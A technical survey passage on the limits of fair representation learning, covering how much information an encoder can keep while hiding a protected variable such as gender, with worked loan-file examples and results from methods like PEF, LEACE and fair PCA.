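In these examples the record determines gender. If the lender has already deleted gender and first names, the groups overlap, because Anna and Peter are both nurses who earn 34. For two groups, Coban and colleagues prove that an encoder can reach H(X | S) only if every record that occurs in both groups makes up the same share of each. The loan file does not meet this condition, since nurses who earn 34 make up a quarter of the women but a sixth of the men.

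The shortfall can be total. Suppose that job title is the only column left. Three quarters of the women and one sixth of the men are nurses. If a nurse receives some code with probability p and an electrician receives it with probability q, then

P(code | woman) − P(code | man) = (3/4 − 1/6)(p − q)

The difference is zero only if p = q. If that holds for every code, the codes reveal nothing about job title. So the encoder has to discard everything, even though H(X | S) is 0.71 bits. In *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015), Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues prove the same for every two-valued record correlated with S.

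An encoder can keep more if it sees S as well as the record. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) compares encoders that see S with those that don't. In the job-title example, an encoder that sees gender could release "nurse" for one sixth of the women and one sixth of the men, and "electrician" for a quarter of each group. Everyone else would get a code meaning "a nurse if this is a woman, an electrician if this is a man". Each code is equally common among women and men, and together the codes keep 0.40 bits.

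For two groups, according to Coban and colleagues, such an encoder can keep at most H(X) − d × H(S) bits. The term d is the total variation distance, the share of one group's records that would have to change to match the other group's distribution. In this example, d is 7/12. Because d is at most 1 and a two-valued S has at most one bit of entropy, an encoder that sees S never has to lose more than one bit.

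The table applies these results to the loan file. For an encoder that sees only the record, *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) reduces the search for the best code to a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Solving it for job title and income gives 1.23 bits.

| Contents of the record | Bits in the record | Limit, H(X \| S) | Most kept if the encoder also sees gender | Most kept if it sees only the record |
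|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns, including gender | 3.32 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Job title and income | 1.97 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| Job title | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0 |

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* that if there are more possible records than groups, an encoder that sees only the record can always keep some information about it while revealing nothing about S. Their proof uses two codes and starts by giving every record a 50 percent chance of each. It then raises the chance of code 1 for some records and lowers it for others, so that the changes cancel out within every group and the code stays independent of S. The amount of information kept can be tiny, especially if some records are rare.

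This guarantee depends on the data being finite. *On Perfect Privacy* shows that if the record and S follow a joint normal distribution, an encoder given only the record cannot keep any information about it without leaking some about S, but an encoder also given S can.

With three or more groups, it can be hard even to tell whether the limit can be reached. Equal frequency of common records is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Coban and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. If the number of groups is fixed, their algorithm runs in polynomial time.

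### Allowing some leakage

A data owner who tolerates a little leakage can keep more of the record. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, define the *privacy funnel* as the least leakage possible when the representation has to keep at least u bits:

ε(u) = min I(Z; S), subject to I(Z; X) ≥ u

They justify measuring leakage in bits with a guarantee that covers other kinds of adversary. For any bounded loss function an adversary wants to minimize, seeing Z reduces the loss by at most a constant times the square root of the leakage, I(Z; S). The guarantee is weak for small leaks, since by their formula a leak of 0.01 bits could still raise an adversary's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

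Calmon and colleagues prove that the least leakage lies between two values:

max(0, u − H(X | S)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u × I(S; X) / H(X)

The lower bound follows from the identity derived earlier, that leakage equals I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S). The first term is at least u and the second is at most H(X | S), so leakage is at least u − H(X | S).

An encoder attains the upper bound if it releases the complete record with probability u / H(X) and a blank otherwise. It then keeps u bits and leaks a fraction u / H(X) of I(S; X). For the loan file, the coin-flipping encoder does this, keeping 1.66 of the 3.32 bits and leaking 0.49 of the 0.97 bits about gender. The lower bound on leakage when 1.66 bits are kept is zero, which is also attainable, since the random pairs keep 2.35 bits without any leakage.

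Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state both bounds correctly but then describe the upper bound as the minimum leakage under partial censoring. The minimum cannot exceed this bound, but the best encoder may leak much less. In the example with four equally likely records, the upper bound is 0.5 bits when u is 1, but an encoder that pairs records across groups keeps one bit and leaks nothing. When u is 1.5, the upper bound is 0.75 bits, but an encoder that releases the complete record half the time and only its cross-group pair otherwise keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5.

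This kind of mixing attains the lower bound for every value of u if the record determines S. The first H(X | S) bits revealed about the record then leak nothing about S, and every further bit leaks one bit about S. Calmon and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which S determines the record. If S is a person's exact age and the record contains only an age band, then every bit about the record is also a bit about S, and the minimum leakage equals the upper bound.

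For most data the minimum lies in between. It is hard to compute because the optimization problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Makhdoumi and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts with a separate code for every record, then repeatedly merges the two codes whose merger reduces leakage most, as long as at least u bits remain.

A test of the algorithm used 1994 US census data, with age and income level as the protected variables and age, gender and education as the record. A second version looked for the most leakage at each level of retained information, and the gap between the two results is the amount a careless encoder could leak unnecessarily. The greedy algorithm is limited because it only merges codes and never makes random choices. In the example with 90 percent electricians, it could hide gender completely only by merging everything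 into one code.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) applies similar tools when the later task is known. It also allows a fixed amount of leakage, but it maximizes information about the task and limits how many bits Z may contain about the record.

### From the bound to an algorithm

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues turned their analysis into a method called the perfect erasure function, or PEF. It assumes that:

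- the records and the protected variable each have finitely many possible values;
- there are more possible records than groups;
- no record occurs in more than one group;
- the encoder sees only the record.

PEF first estimates how common each record is within its group. If the groups' lists of probabilities are the same apart from their order, it gives matching records the same code, as in the example with four equally likely records. Otherwise, it chooses a distribution for the codes and maps each group onto it with a minimum-entropy coupling.

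Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, so PEF uses a fast approximation that gives a coupling whose entropy is within 0.53 bits of the minimum. To choose the distribution of the codes, PEF tries each group's distribution and one found by Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It keeps the best of these, which may not be the best possible.

The first experiments used artificial data, for which the limits are known. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues placed random points in three-dimensional space, divided them into two groups with no points in common, and sampled 10,000 records per group. One classifier tried to predict the group from the representation, and another tried to identify the original point. When the groups had matching distributions, PEF reached the limit, H(X | S), and the first classifier could not detect the group. When the distributions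 differed, PEF still hid the group but kept less information than the limit allows. Coban and colleagues' result implies that a better set of codes would remove this shortfall, which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues considered inevitable.

The other methods either leaked the group or lost much of the other information. Two linear methods, INLP and LEACE, kept much of the record but leaked a lot about the group. They protect only against classifiers that separate groups with a straight line or flat surface. An algorithm designed for the privacy funnel performed similarly. The nonlinear methods FaRM and KRaM hid the group well, but squeezed the points into a small region and lost much of the information that distinguished them. That loss was avoidable, since PEF hid the group in the same data and kept far more of that information.

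Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also ran two experiments on real language data. They removed gender from GloVe embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and religion from embeddings of online comments. The paper describes the comment embeddings as GPT-4 representations, but OpenAI's separate embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, produced them. Mutual information with the original is hard to estimate for such data, so the researchers trained a neural network to rebuild the original embeddings and measured its squared error.

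In both experiments, PEF leaked much less than the other methods, but it retained only about as much information as FaRM, KRaM and the privacy-funnel algorithm. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that PEF lost its earlier advantage in retained information because it had to estimate the distributions from a limited sample. When they used the censored comments to predict how toxic each comment was, predictions from PEF's version depended less on religion than those from the other methods, with only a small increase in error.

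### How far the assumptions limit the result

The assumption that the groups share no records is a strong one, because it means that the record determines the protected variable. An encoder can then identify a record's group and choose a code for that group. It cannot do this if some records could come from either group, and more information may be lost. In the loan file, for example, with only job title and income, the best possible encoder keeps 1.23 bits, which is less than the H(X | S) of 1.48 bits.

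The assumption can also appear to hold in a sample of detailed records when it doesn't. Almost every comment has a unique embedding, so two groups of comments will rarely share one, even if religion is hard to predict from a new comment. PEF could pair the comments in the sample and hide religion perfectly within it, but those pairs don't determine how to encode new comments. For that, PEF needs a model of how each group's embeddings are distributed.

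Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues justify treating the data as finite by pointing out that the number of English words is finite. This is reasonable for a fixed list of word embeddings but less convincing for comments, because people can always write new ones. They estimated the distributions of their real data with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each observed point and adds the bumps together. The estimate becomes less reliable as the number of dimensions grows, and the comment embeddings have 3,072. The guarantee of zero leakage applies to the estimated distribution, so any error in the estimate can leak information about S.

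## What determines the reconstruction error that a paper reports?

Loss measured in bits is convenient for proofs but hard to estimate from real data, so most papers report a decoder's squared error. This error depends on how thoroughly the encoder hides S, the units of the columns, the size of the representation, whether the decoder may use S, and what the researchers compare the rebuilt record with. Two papers can therefore report very different errors for equally good encoders. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the smallest possible error has an exact formula, which makes the effects of these factors easier to separate.

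### The smallest linear change

An encoder is linear if each number in its output is a weighted sum of the columns plus a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found the smallest linear change to a set of records that removes every linear trace of S, meaning that no linear predictor of S can do better than a constant guess. They proved that no linear trace remains if and only if all groups have the same average record, or equivalently, every column has zero covariance with S.

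Let Σxx be the covariance matrix of the columns and Σxs the list of each column's covariance with S. If S has two values and Σxx is invertible, the LEACE eraser is

new x = x − Σxs × ŝ / q

Here ŝ = Σxsᵀ Σxx⁻¹ (x − average) is the best linear prediction of S, measured from its average, and q = Σxsᵀ Σxx⁻¹ Σxs is the variance of that prediction. The eraser predicts S from the record, then moves the record along the line that joins the two group averages, by an amount proportional to the prediction. Because ŝ has variance q, the average squared change is |Σxs|² × q / q², or

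error = |Σxs|² / (Σxsᵀ Σxx⁻¹ Σxs)

If a linear encoder removes all linear traces of S, no linear decoder can rebuild the record with less error than LEACE leaves. The encoder and decoder together make a linear change to the record, and their output is still uncorrelated with S because weighted sums of columns uncorrelated with S are also uncorrelated with S. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE makes the smallest linear change that leaves the data uncorrelated with S.

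LEACE hides S only from linear predictors. It would leave gender exposed in the loan file's shifted incomes because the group averages already match. He et al. also point out that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more than half the time.

### An example with two columns

Suppose S is +1 for half the people and −1 for the rest. Column x1 is 2S plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, so its variance is 5. Column x2 is unrelated to S and x1 and has variance 4. The total variance is 9.

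Only x1 is correlated with S, so Σxs is (2, 0) and the formula gives 4 / (4/5) = 5. A linear eraser that takes only the record as input has to delete x1 completely, and x2 contains no information about x1.

An eraser that also receives S can do better by subtracting 2S from x1, which leaves only the noise. The change is always 2 in size, so the error is 4. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE. If the decoder receives S as well, it can add 2S back and the error is zero. If only the decoder receives S, the encoder still deletes x1, but the decoder can estimate x1 as 2S, so the only error comes from the noise.

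| | Decoder receives only Z | Decoder receives Z and S |
|---|---|---|
| Linear encoder sees only the record | 5 | 1 |
| Encoder also sees S | 4 | 0 |

All four errors describe the same data, with S hidden completely each time.

The error of 4 is the between-group variance, the part of the total variance that comes from the difference between the group averages. For a linear eraser without access to S, the error is that variance divided by R², the share of the variance in S that a linear regression on the record explains. Here R² is 0.8, so the error is 4 / 0.8 = 5. Lack of access to S therefore raises the error only slightly when the record nearly determines S, but can multiply it many times when the two are weakly related. If x1 were 0.1 × S plus the same noise, the between-group variance would be only 0.01, but an eraser without access to S would still have to delete the whole column,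 for an error of 1.01. Job title also had to be deleted entirely when it was the only column left in the loan file.

The between-group variance is also a lower limit for nonlinear methods. If Z is independent of S and the decoder receives nothing else, the rebuilt record is also independent of S, and therefore uncorrelated with it. Belrose and colleagues prove that no version of the data that is uncorrelated with S can be closer to the original, on average, than the one Oracle LEACE produces. For income in the loan file, the between-group variance is 20.2 of a total of 56.8. If a neural network has a lower error on income, then, apart from sampling error, either Z still contains some information about gender or the decoder received gender as an input.

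### Units

The linear eraser in the example loses 5 of 9 units of variance, or 56 percent. Recording x1 in units ten times larger, such as decimetres instead of centimetres, reduces its variance from 5 to 0.05. The eraser still deletes the whole column, but the loss is now 0.05 out of 4.05, or about 1 percent. In units ten times smaller, the loss would be 99 percent. Many researchers first rescale every column to the same variance, which would make the loss 50 percent.

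Belrose and colleagues prove that the same linear eraser is best under any weighting of the columns, so the choice of units changes the reported error but not which linear eraser is optimal. This result does not extend to an encoder trained on a weighted sum of reconstruction error and leakage, because training puts more weight on preserving columns with large variance.

Percentages are especially hard to interpret for embeddings with hundreds of columns. If a researcher rescales an embedding so that every direction has the same variance, hiding a two-valued S with LEACE always removes exactly one direction. With 768 columns, that is 0.13 percent of the variance, however useful the information in that direction was.

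### The same information with half the error

Two erasers can keep the same information and have different errors. In another of Belrose and colleagues' examples, x1 and S are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x2 is the sum x1 + S. Before LEACE, researchers usually erased S with an orthogonal projection, which here sets x2 to zero and has an error of 2. LEACE replaces x2 with x1 and has an error of 1. Both outputs reveal x1 and nothing more. LEACE's error is lower because its output already includes the best linear reconstruction of x2 from x1.

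This difference can affect a model that uses the altered data. Belrose and colleagues removed linear traces of part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how many bits per byte each model needed to predict text. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits originally and 1.73 after LEACE. After SAL, an orthogonal projection that also removes all linear traces, it needed 3.24, more than the 2.90 needed by a predictor that uses only the frequency of each word fragment. Removing the same number of random directions left the figure at 0.69. A researcher using only SAL would have attributed far too much of the damage to the loss of part-of-speech information.

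Some methods also remove more directions than necessary. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict S and deletes the direction it uses. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to part of speech in BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat the majority-class rate. LEACE removed all linear traces by deleting only 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's embeddings of the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. Of three linear methods, only LEACE reduced logistic regression to random guessing with a small change to the embeddings, although RLACE, Ravfogel and colleagues' adversarial method, came close. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

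### Decoders that receive the protected variable

Louizos and colleagues give the protected variable S to both the encoder and the decoder. According to *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018), their training maximizes a lower bound on ln p(x | s), the log-probability of a record given S. This score can't be compared with the score of a model that doesn't receive S, because S already contains some information about the record.

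Simai and colleagues give S only to the decoder, and they prove that this is the right way to measure what a censored representation keeps. If Z is independent of S, and the encoder makes no random choices, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S)

The data determine H(X | S), so keeping more information about the record is the same as leaving less uncertainty about it for someone who has both Z and S. If a decoder with Z and S rebuilds every record exactly, Z keeps the maximum of H(X | S) bits.

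Suppose the encoder in the two-column example instead releases x2 and the absolute value of x1. The two groups are mirror images around zero, so the absolute value has the same distribution in both, and even a nonlinear adversary cannot infer anything about S. Without S, a decoder cannot recover the sign of x1, so its best estimate is zero and its error is 5, the same as if the encoder had deleted the column. A decoder given S gets the sign right about 98 percent of the time, and its error is about 0.02. Only this second error shows that the encoder kept nearly everything about x1 except what S would reveal.

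The relevant error depends on whether the user of the data has S. Someone who receives Z without S cannot reconstruct x1 with an error of 0.02, so the correct figure for them is 5. The lower figure measures how much information other than S remains in Z.

The proof is about bits, and squared error corresponds to them exactly only when it is zero. Otherwise, losing one bit about a column with a large variance can raise the error more than losing several bits about a column with a small one. Simai and colleagues therefore derive a separate guarantee for small errors. Besides assuming that S is independent of everything else in the record, now called U, they assume that U can be recovered stably from the record and S: changing the record by some distance changes the recovered U by at most L times as much. If the reconstruction error is at most ε, the average squared error in recovering U is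 then at most L²ε. If U also has finitely many values, at least a distance Δ apart, choosing the nearest value is wrong with probability at most

4L²ε / Δ²

When L and Δ are both 1 and the error is 0.01, at most 4 percent of the choices are wrong. If U has 16 equally likely values, the bound then guarantees that Z keeps at least 3.6 of U's 4 bits. At an error of 0.25, the bound no longer guarantees that Z keeps any information about U.

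Z can satisfy this guarantee perfectly without hiding S, for example by being an unchanged copy of the data. A low error from a decoder that is given S is therefore not evidence of censoring.

In real data, U and S are rarely independent. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of this dependence on artificial records generated from three independent numbers and a protected variable, S, with four values. They varied how strongly S depended on the first number and kept it independent of the other two. However strong the dependence was, a neural-network adversary given Z predicted S with an accuracy near the 25 percent expected from guessing. The first number became harder to recover from Z as its link to S grew stronger, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable. A single error averaged over all three numbers would not show that the loss was confined to one of them.

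### The size of the representation

Reconstruction error also arises when the representation is too small to hold the record, even if the encoder is not trained to hide S. To measure how much error hiding S adds, researchers need the error of an uncensored encoder of the same size, trained in the same way. Studies of principal component analysis (PCA) are useful because they usually include this baseline.

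PCA replaces each record with k numbers, its coordinates along the k directions in which the data vary most. Multiplying each coordinate by its direction and adding the results gives the rebuilt record. Papers on PCA report the explained variance, which is 100 percent minus the reconstruction error as a percentage of total variance.

Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, adapt PCA to hide group membership. (Another method called fair PCA equalizes reconstruction error between groups without hiding membership.) They first exclude the direction joining the two group averages, then apply ordinary PCA to the remaining directions. This removes all linear traces of the group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, it also hides the group from nonlinear adversaries. For other data, there may be no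 linear projection of the required size that does this.

In *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead try to match the groups' whole distributions. They look for the k directions that explain the most variance while keeping the MMD between the groups below a chosen limit. In their artificial example, two groups had the same average and covariance matrix, but one was a single cloud of points and the other was two separate clouds. Their method removed this difference, which an earlier method that compares only averages and covariances had left visible.

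Kleindessner and colleagues compared these methods on the Adult census data, which has 97 columns after preprocessing. The table shows averages over ten random train/test splits. The parity gap is in percentage points and is measured on the predictions of a nonlinear classifier that predicts income from the representation.

| Method | Explained variance, k = 2 | MMD² | Parity gap | Explained variance, k = 10 | MMD² | Parity gap |
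|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | 7.8% | 0.349 | 20 | 21.8% | 0.195 | 16 |
| Equal averages | 6.4% | 0.009 | 6 | 19.6% | 0.014 | 16 |
| Equal averages, similar covariances | 4.3% | 0.003 | 1 | 15.8% | 0.005 | 15 |
| Matched distributions, loose limit | 6.1% | 0.005 | 2 | 18.9% | 0.005 | 15 |
| Matched distributions, strict limit | 5.8% | 0.005 | 1 | 12.4% | 0.002 | 5 |
| INLP | 2.1% | 0.003 | 1 | 10.8% | 0.004 | 10 |
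| RLACE | 2.0% | 0.007 | 2 | 10.3% | 0.007 | 12 |

With two dimensions, plain PCA, which hides nothing, has an error of 92.2 percent of the total variance. The equal-averages method has an error of 93.6 percent, which would look very large without that baseline. A paper could correctly report the loss from hiding the group as 1.4 percentage points of variance, a 1.5 percent increase in error, or an 18 percent fall in explained variance.

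INLP and RLACE keep about a third as much variance as the equal-averages method at this size. Much of their loss is avoidable because neither method selects its directions to preserve variance.

Linear hiding can leave a large parity gap when the classifier is nonlinear. With ten dimensions, equalizing the averages lowers MMD² from 0.195 to 0.014 and a linear classifier's parity gap from 18 points to 4, but the nonlinear classifier's gap is still 16 points.

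The explained variance of the fair methods also slightly understates how much information their k numbers retain. These methods rebuild records with an orthogonal projection, which Belrose and colleagues show is generally not the best choice once the encoder has excluded a direction. A better linear decoder might recover more from the same k numbers. It would not improve plain PCA, so the comparison can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by hiding the group.

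Lee and colleagues also tested their method on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and on German Credit, where the protected variable was age. Each cell gives the explained variance, with MMD² in brackets.

| Dataset and size | Plain PCA | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2 of 11 dimensions | 39.3% (0.092) | 34.0% (0.005) | 11.8% (0.002) |
| COMPAS, 10 of 11 dimensions | 100% (0.241) | 87.8% (0.014) | 87.8% (0.014) |
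| German Credit, 2 of 57 dimensions | 11.4% (0.147) | 10.2% (0.018) | 9.4% (0.016) |
| German Credit, 10 of 57 dimensions | 38.3% (0.130) | 34.1% (0.020) | 17.0% (0.013) |

The loose limit removes most of the measured difference between the groups and only modestly reduces the explained variance. In two of the four rows, the strict limit then removes half or more of the remaining explained variance for a small further reduction in MMD². MMD² values are comparable only within a row, because Lee and colleagues choose the kernel's width separately for each dataset and size.

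Some of the loss under the strict limit may come from the search for good directions, because the method finds only a local optimum. Lee and colleagues mark some runs that reached the maximum number of steps before meeting the stopping rule. On the Adult data with ten dimensions, they report 15.5 percent explained variance under the strict limit. Kleindessner and colleagues reran the same code in the same setting and got 12.4 percent.

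Compression can itself hide information. *TEMPER* (2026) applies fair PCA to face templates, the lists of numbers that recognition systems compare to check whether two photographs show the same person. The match rate below is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts when it also accepts one in a thousand different-person pairs.

| Numbers in the template | Match rate | Gender leakage, strongest attacker | Gender leakage, logistic regression |
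|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 82.0% | 58.4% | 48.9% |
| 42 | 92.0% | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| 62 | 94.9% | 80.6% | 49.2% |
| 128 | 97.1% | 93.4% | 48.2% |

Fair PCA removes all linear traces of gender at every template size, so logistic regression never predicts gender better than chance. The strongest attacker, however, succeeds much more often as the template grows. With 42 numbers, plain PCA has the same match rate as fair PCA, 92.0 percent, and almost the same leakage to the strongest attacker, 70.7 percent. Nearly all the protection against nonlinear attackers therefore comes from the template's small size. Comparing a small censored template with a large uncensored one would have made this protection look like an effect of fair PCA.

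### Training records and new records

An encoder and decoder usually do better on the records used to train them than on new ones. In an extreme case, the encoder could give each of the ten people in the loan file a random number, and the decoder could memorize which row belongs to which number. The reconstruction error on those ten rows would be zero. An adversary trained on five of the people and tested on the other five would predict gender no better than guessing, so the representation would seem to hide gender perfectly while losing nothing. But the decoder would be useless for an eleventh applicant. Measuring both reconstruction and leakage on new records avoids this misleading result.

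Linear methods have fewer parameters, but they also depend on the sample. In *TEMPER*, the group averages agree to within 10⁻¹³ on the training data after fair PCA or LEACE, but they will differ slightly in new data. Sampling can also cause unnecessary loss. Even if S is unrelated to every column, the sample covariances will almost never be exactly zero. LEACE will then remove a direction, because its formula depends on the pattern of the covariances across columns and ignores their overall size. With 100 unrelated columns of equal variance, this would remove about 1 percent of the total variance.

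### A photograph without the text

If the original record contains the information that the encoder should remove, comparing the reconstruction with that record counts successful removal as error. Edwards and Storkey avoided this problem when they tested whether their method could remove text from photographs of faces.

The experiment used 10,168 photographs, reduced to 100 by 80 greyscale pixels, with text added at a random position to half of the training images. The protected variable S indicated whether an image contained text. The representation was itself an image, so the adversary examined the whole picture for signs of text. To produce this image, the system divided a photograph into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and a classifier estimated the probability that each patch contained text. If the probability was above 0.7, an autoencoder redrew the patch. Otherwise, the system copied it.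 Training never used a pair of images showing the same photograph with and without text.

For evaluation, Edwards and Storkey kept pairs of photographs with and without text, using 200 pairs to choose the settings and 49 for the final test. They gave the system the version with text and measured the squared error against the clean version. Measuring against the input instead can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose adding the text changes a photograph by a squared distance T. A system that copies its input has an error of zero against the input and T against the clean photograph, and these errors are swapped for a system that removes the text perfectly.

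Edwards and Storkey used this error to choose settings such as the number of units in each network, but they present the final results only as sample pictures. They describe the new images as "quite plausible", with flaws visible on zooming in. Without error figures, nobody can compare the method numerically with later ones.

The researchers have a clean target here because they added the text themselves. Nobody has a version of a real loan application with gender and all its effects removed. Simai and colleagues could make a similar comparison in their simulation because they knew the rule that generated the data. They changed the value of S given to the decoder and compared its output with the record the same case would have had under the new value. For real people, that record is unknown, so researchers compare the output with the original record and count the removal of gender's effects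 as part of the error.

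## When does hiding the variable cost accuracy on a later task?

Reconstruction error gives the most weight to the columns that vary most, but a later task may depend on a single column that hardly varies. An encoder with a very small reconstruction error can therefore still make the task much less accurate, while a very large error can occur without reducing the task's accuracy.

Suppose a lender holds two unrelated columns about its customers. Column x1 records whether a customer missed a payment last year. Half the customers are coded +1 and the rest −1, so its variance is 1. Column x2 is the account balance, with a variance of 99. The later task is to predict default, and in this example the customers who missed a payment are exactly those who default. The table shows the effect of using a linear eraser such as LEACE to hide a variable S correlated with only one of the columns.

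| S is correlated with | The eraser deletes | Reconstruction error | Accuracy at predicting default |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payments | x1 | 1% of the variance | falls from 100% to 50% |
| balance | x2 | 99% of the variance | stays at 100% |

A nonlinear encoder whose only input is the record would also have to discard x1 in the first case, because x1 has only two values. The accuracy lost on a later task depends on how S is related to the target, Y, and reconstruction error does not measure that relationship.

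### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y is 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A classifier that uses only a representation independent of S satisfies statistical parity, so the bound applies to it.

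The proof is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the base rates and e₁ and e₂ the error rates. Under parity, the classifier predicts Y = 1 for the same share of each group, r. Within a group, the predicted share can differ from the actual share only because some predictions are wrong, so

|p₁ − r| ≤ e₁ and |p₂ − r| ≤ e₂

The distance from p₁ to p₂ is at most the distance from p₁ to r plus the distance from r to p₂. Therefore

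|p₁ − p₂| ≤ e₁ + e₂

If parity holds only approximately, the same argument gives a weaker bound: the error rates add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the parity gap.

An encoder that is not given S may be unable to achieve the minimum total error. Suppose S matches x1 for 80 percent of the lender's customers. The base rates of default in the two groups are 80 and 20 percent, so the groups' error rates must add up to at least 60 percentage points. An encoder that is given S can achieve this minimum by predicting default for 80 percent of each group, which is correct for everyone in one group and wrong for 60 percent of the other. An encoder that is given only the record has to discard x1 to hide S, and the error rates add up to 100 points.

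In the Adult census data, Y is whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, and at least one group has an error rate of 9.85 percent or more. Overall error can be lower because it weights each group by its size. If all the errors fell on women, the smaller group at 32.7 percent of the data, a classifier could be wrong about 19.7 percent of them while its overall error was 0.327 × 19.7, or 6.4 percent.

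Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict income from these data, with an adversary that tried to infer gender from the network's last hidden layer. They raised the adversary's weight in steps. The figures are percentages, and their sums and differences are in percentage points.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Parity gap |
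|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

These results are consistent with the bound but do not test it, because the errors already added up to 27.5 points without any censoring. Reducing the parity gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points added only 0.9 points to overall error, while the final 0.4-point reduction added another 3.5. Always predicting a low income would satisfy parity exactly, with an overall error of 24.6 percent, so the heaviest weight raised the network's error about halfway to that of a useless classifier while barely improving parity.

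With censoring, the difference between the two groups' error rates fell by about a point and then rose again to 11.2, close to where it began. Zhao and Gordon, who also expected censoring to narrow this difference, describe it as gradually falling despite the later rise.

### The cost in bits

Error rates ignore how certain a prediction is. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived a companion result for log-loss, also called cross-entropy. They assume that Y and S each have two values and that the record determines both. If Z is independent of S, then the most information it can keep about Y is

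max I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − |p₁ − p₂| × H(S)

The log-loss of any predictor that uses Z is therefore at least |p₁ − p₂| × H(S). This bound has the same form as the limit on how much of a whole record an encoder that sees S can keep, with Y in place of the record.

In the Adult data, H(Y) is 0.80 bits and H(S) is 0.91 bits, so hiding gender completely loses at least 0.197 × 0.91 = 0.18 bits of information about income. The actual loss may differ because the census records do not determine income. The loss is highest when the groups are equal in size. If one group is very small, an encoder can hide S by reducing accuracy on that group alone, which barely affects the average.

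Zhao and colleagues also found the least leakage possible when Z keeps everything about Y. It is I(S; Y), which for the Adult figures is only 0.04 bits. An owner who insists on zero leakage therefore gives up 0.18 bits about income to hide 0.04 bits about gender. By choosing at random between the two best encoders for each person, the owner can also reach any point on the straight line between these extremes. A representation is wasteful if it does worse than that line, which happens when

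I(S; Z) / I(S; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (|p₁ − p₂| × H(S)) > 1

For example, a representation that leaks 0.02 bits about gender and loses 0.15 bits about income scores about 1.4, so a better representation must exist under the same assumptions.

When Y is a number and the loss is squared error, hiding S increases the error by at least the variance of Y times the squared correlation between Y and S. For income in the ten-person loan file, this minimum increase is 20.2, the same between-group variance that limited reconstruction accuracy.

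Hiding the protected variable S need not reduce accuracy if the task label Y is independent of S and the record determines Y. An encoder can then release Y itself, which contains no information about S and is all the task requires. If the record doesn't determine Y, accuracy can fall even when Y is independent of S. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, half of each group repay their loans, and the only column is an old credit flag that is on for every man and for the women who repay. Predictions of repayment from the flag are right 75 percent of the time. An encoder that sees only the flag has to discard it to hide gender, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. An encoder that also sees gender could keep the flag for women and replace it with a coin flip for men, which would hide gender and keep accuracy at 75 percent.

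### A limit from the labels and a limit from the data

The credit flag shows that accuracy can suffer for two reasons: Y may be related to S, or the available data may not allow an encoder to separate them. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, define a limit for each. Both come from minimizing

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × dependence between Z and S

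for a range of weights λ. The *label-space* limit allows Z to be anything computed from the true values of Y and S, so it depends only on how those two are related. The *data-space* limit allows only representations computed from the record X, so it can never be better than the label-space limit. Results between the two are impossible with the current data but might become possible with more.

The label-space limit depends on the fairness criterion. Under statistical parity, even a predictor with access to Y must make mistakes when base rates differ between groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only that people with Y = 1 receive a positive prediction equally often in every group. A perfect predictor satisfies this, so the label-space limit stays at 100 percent accuracy.

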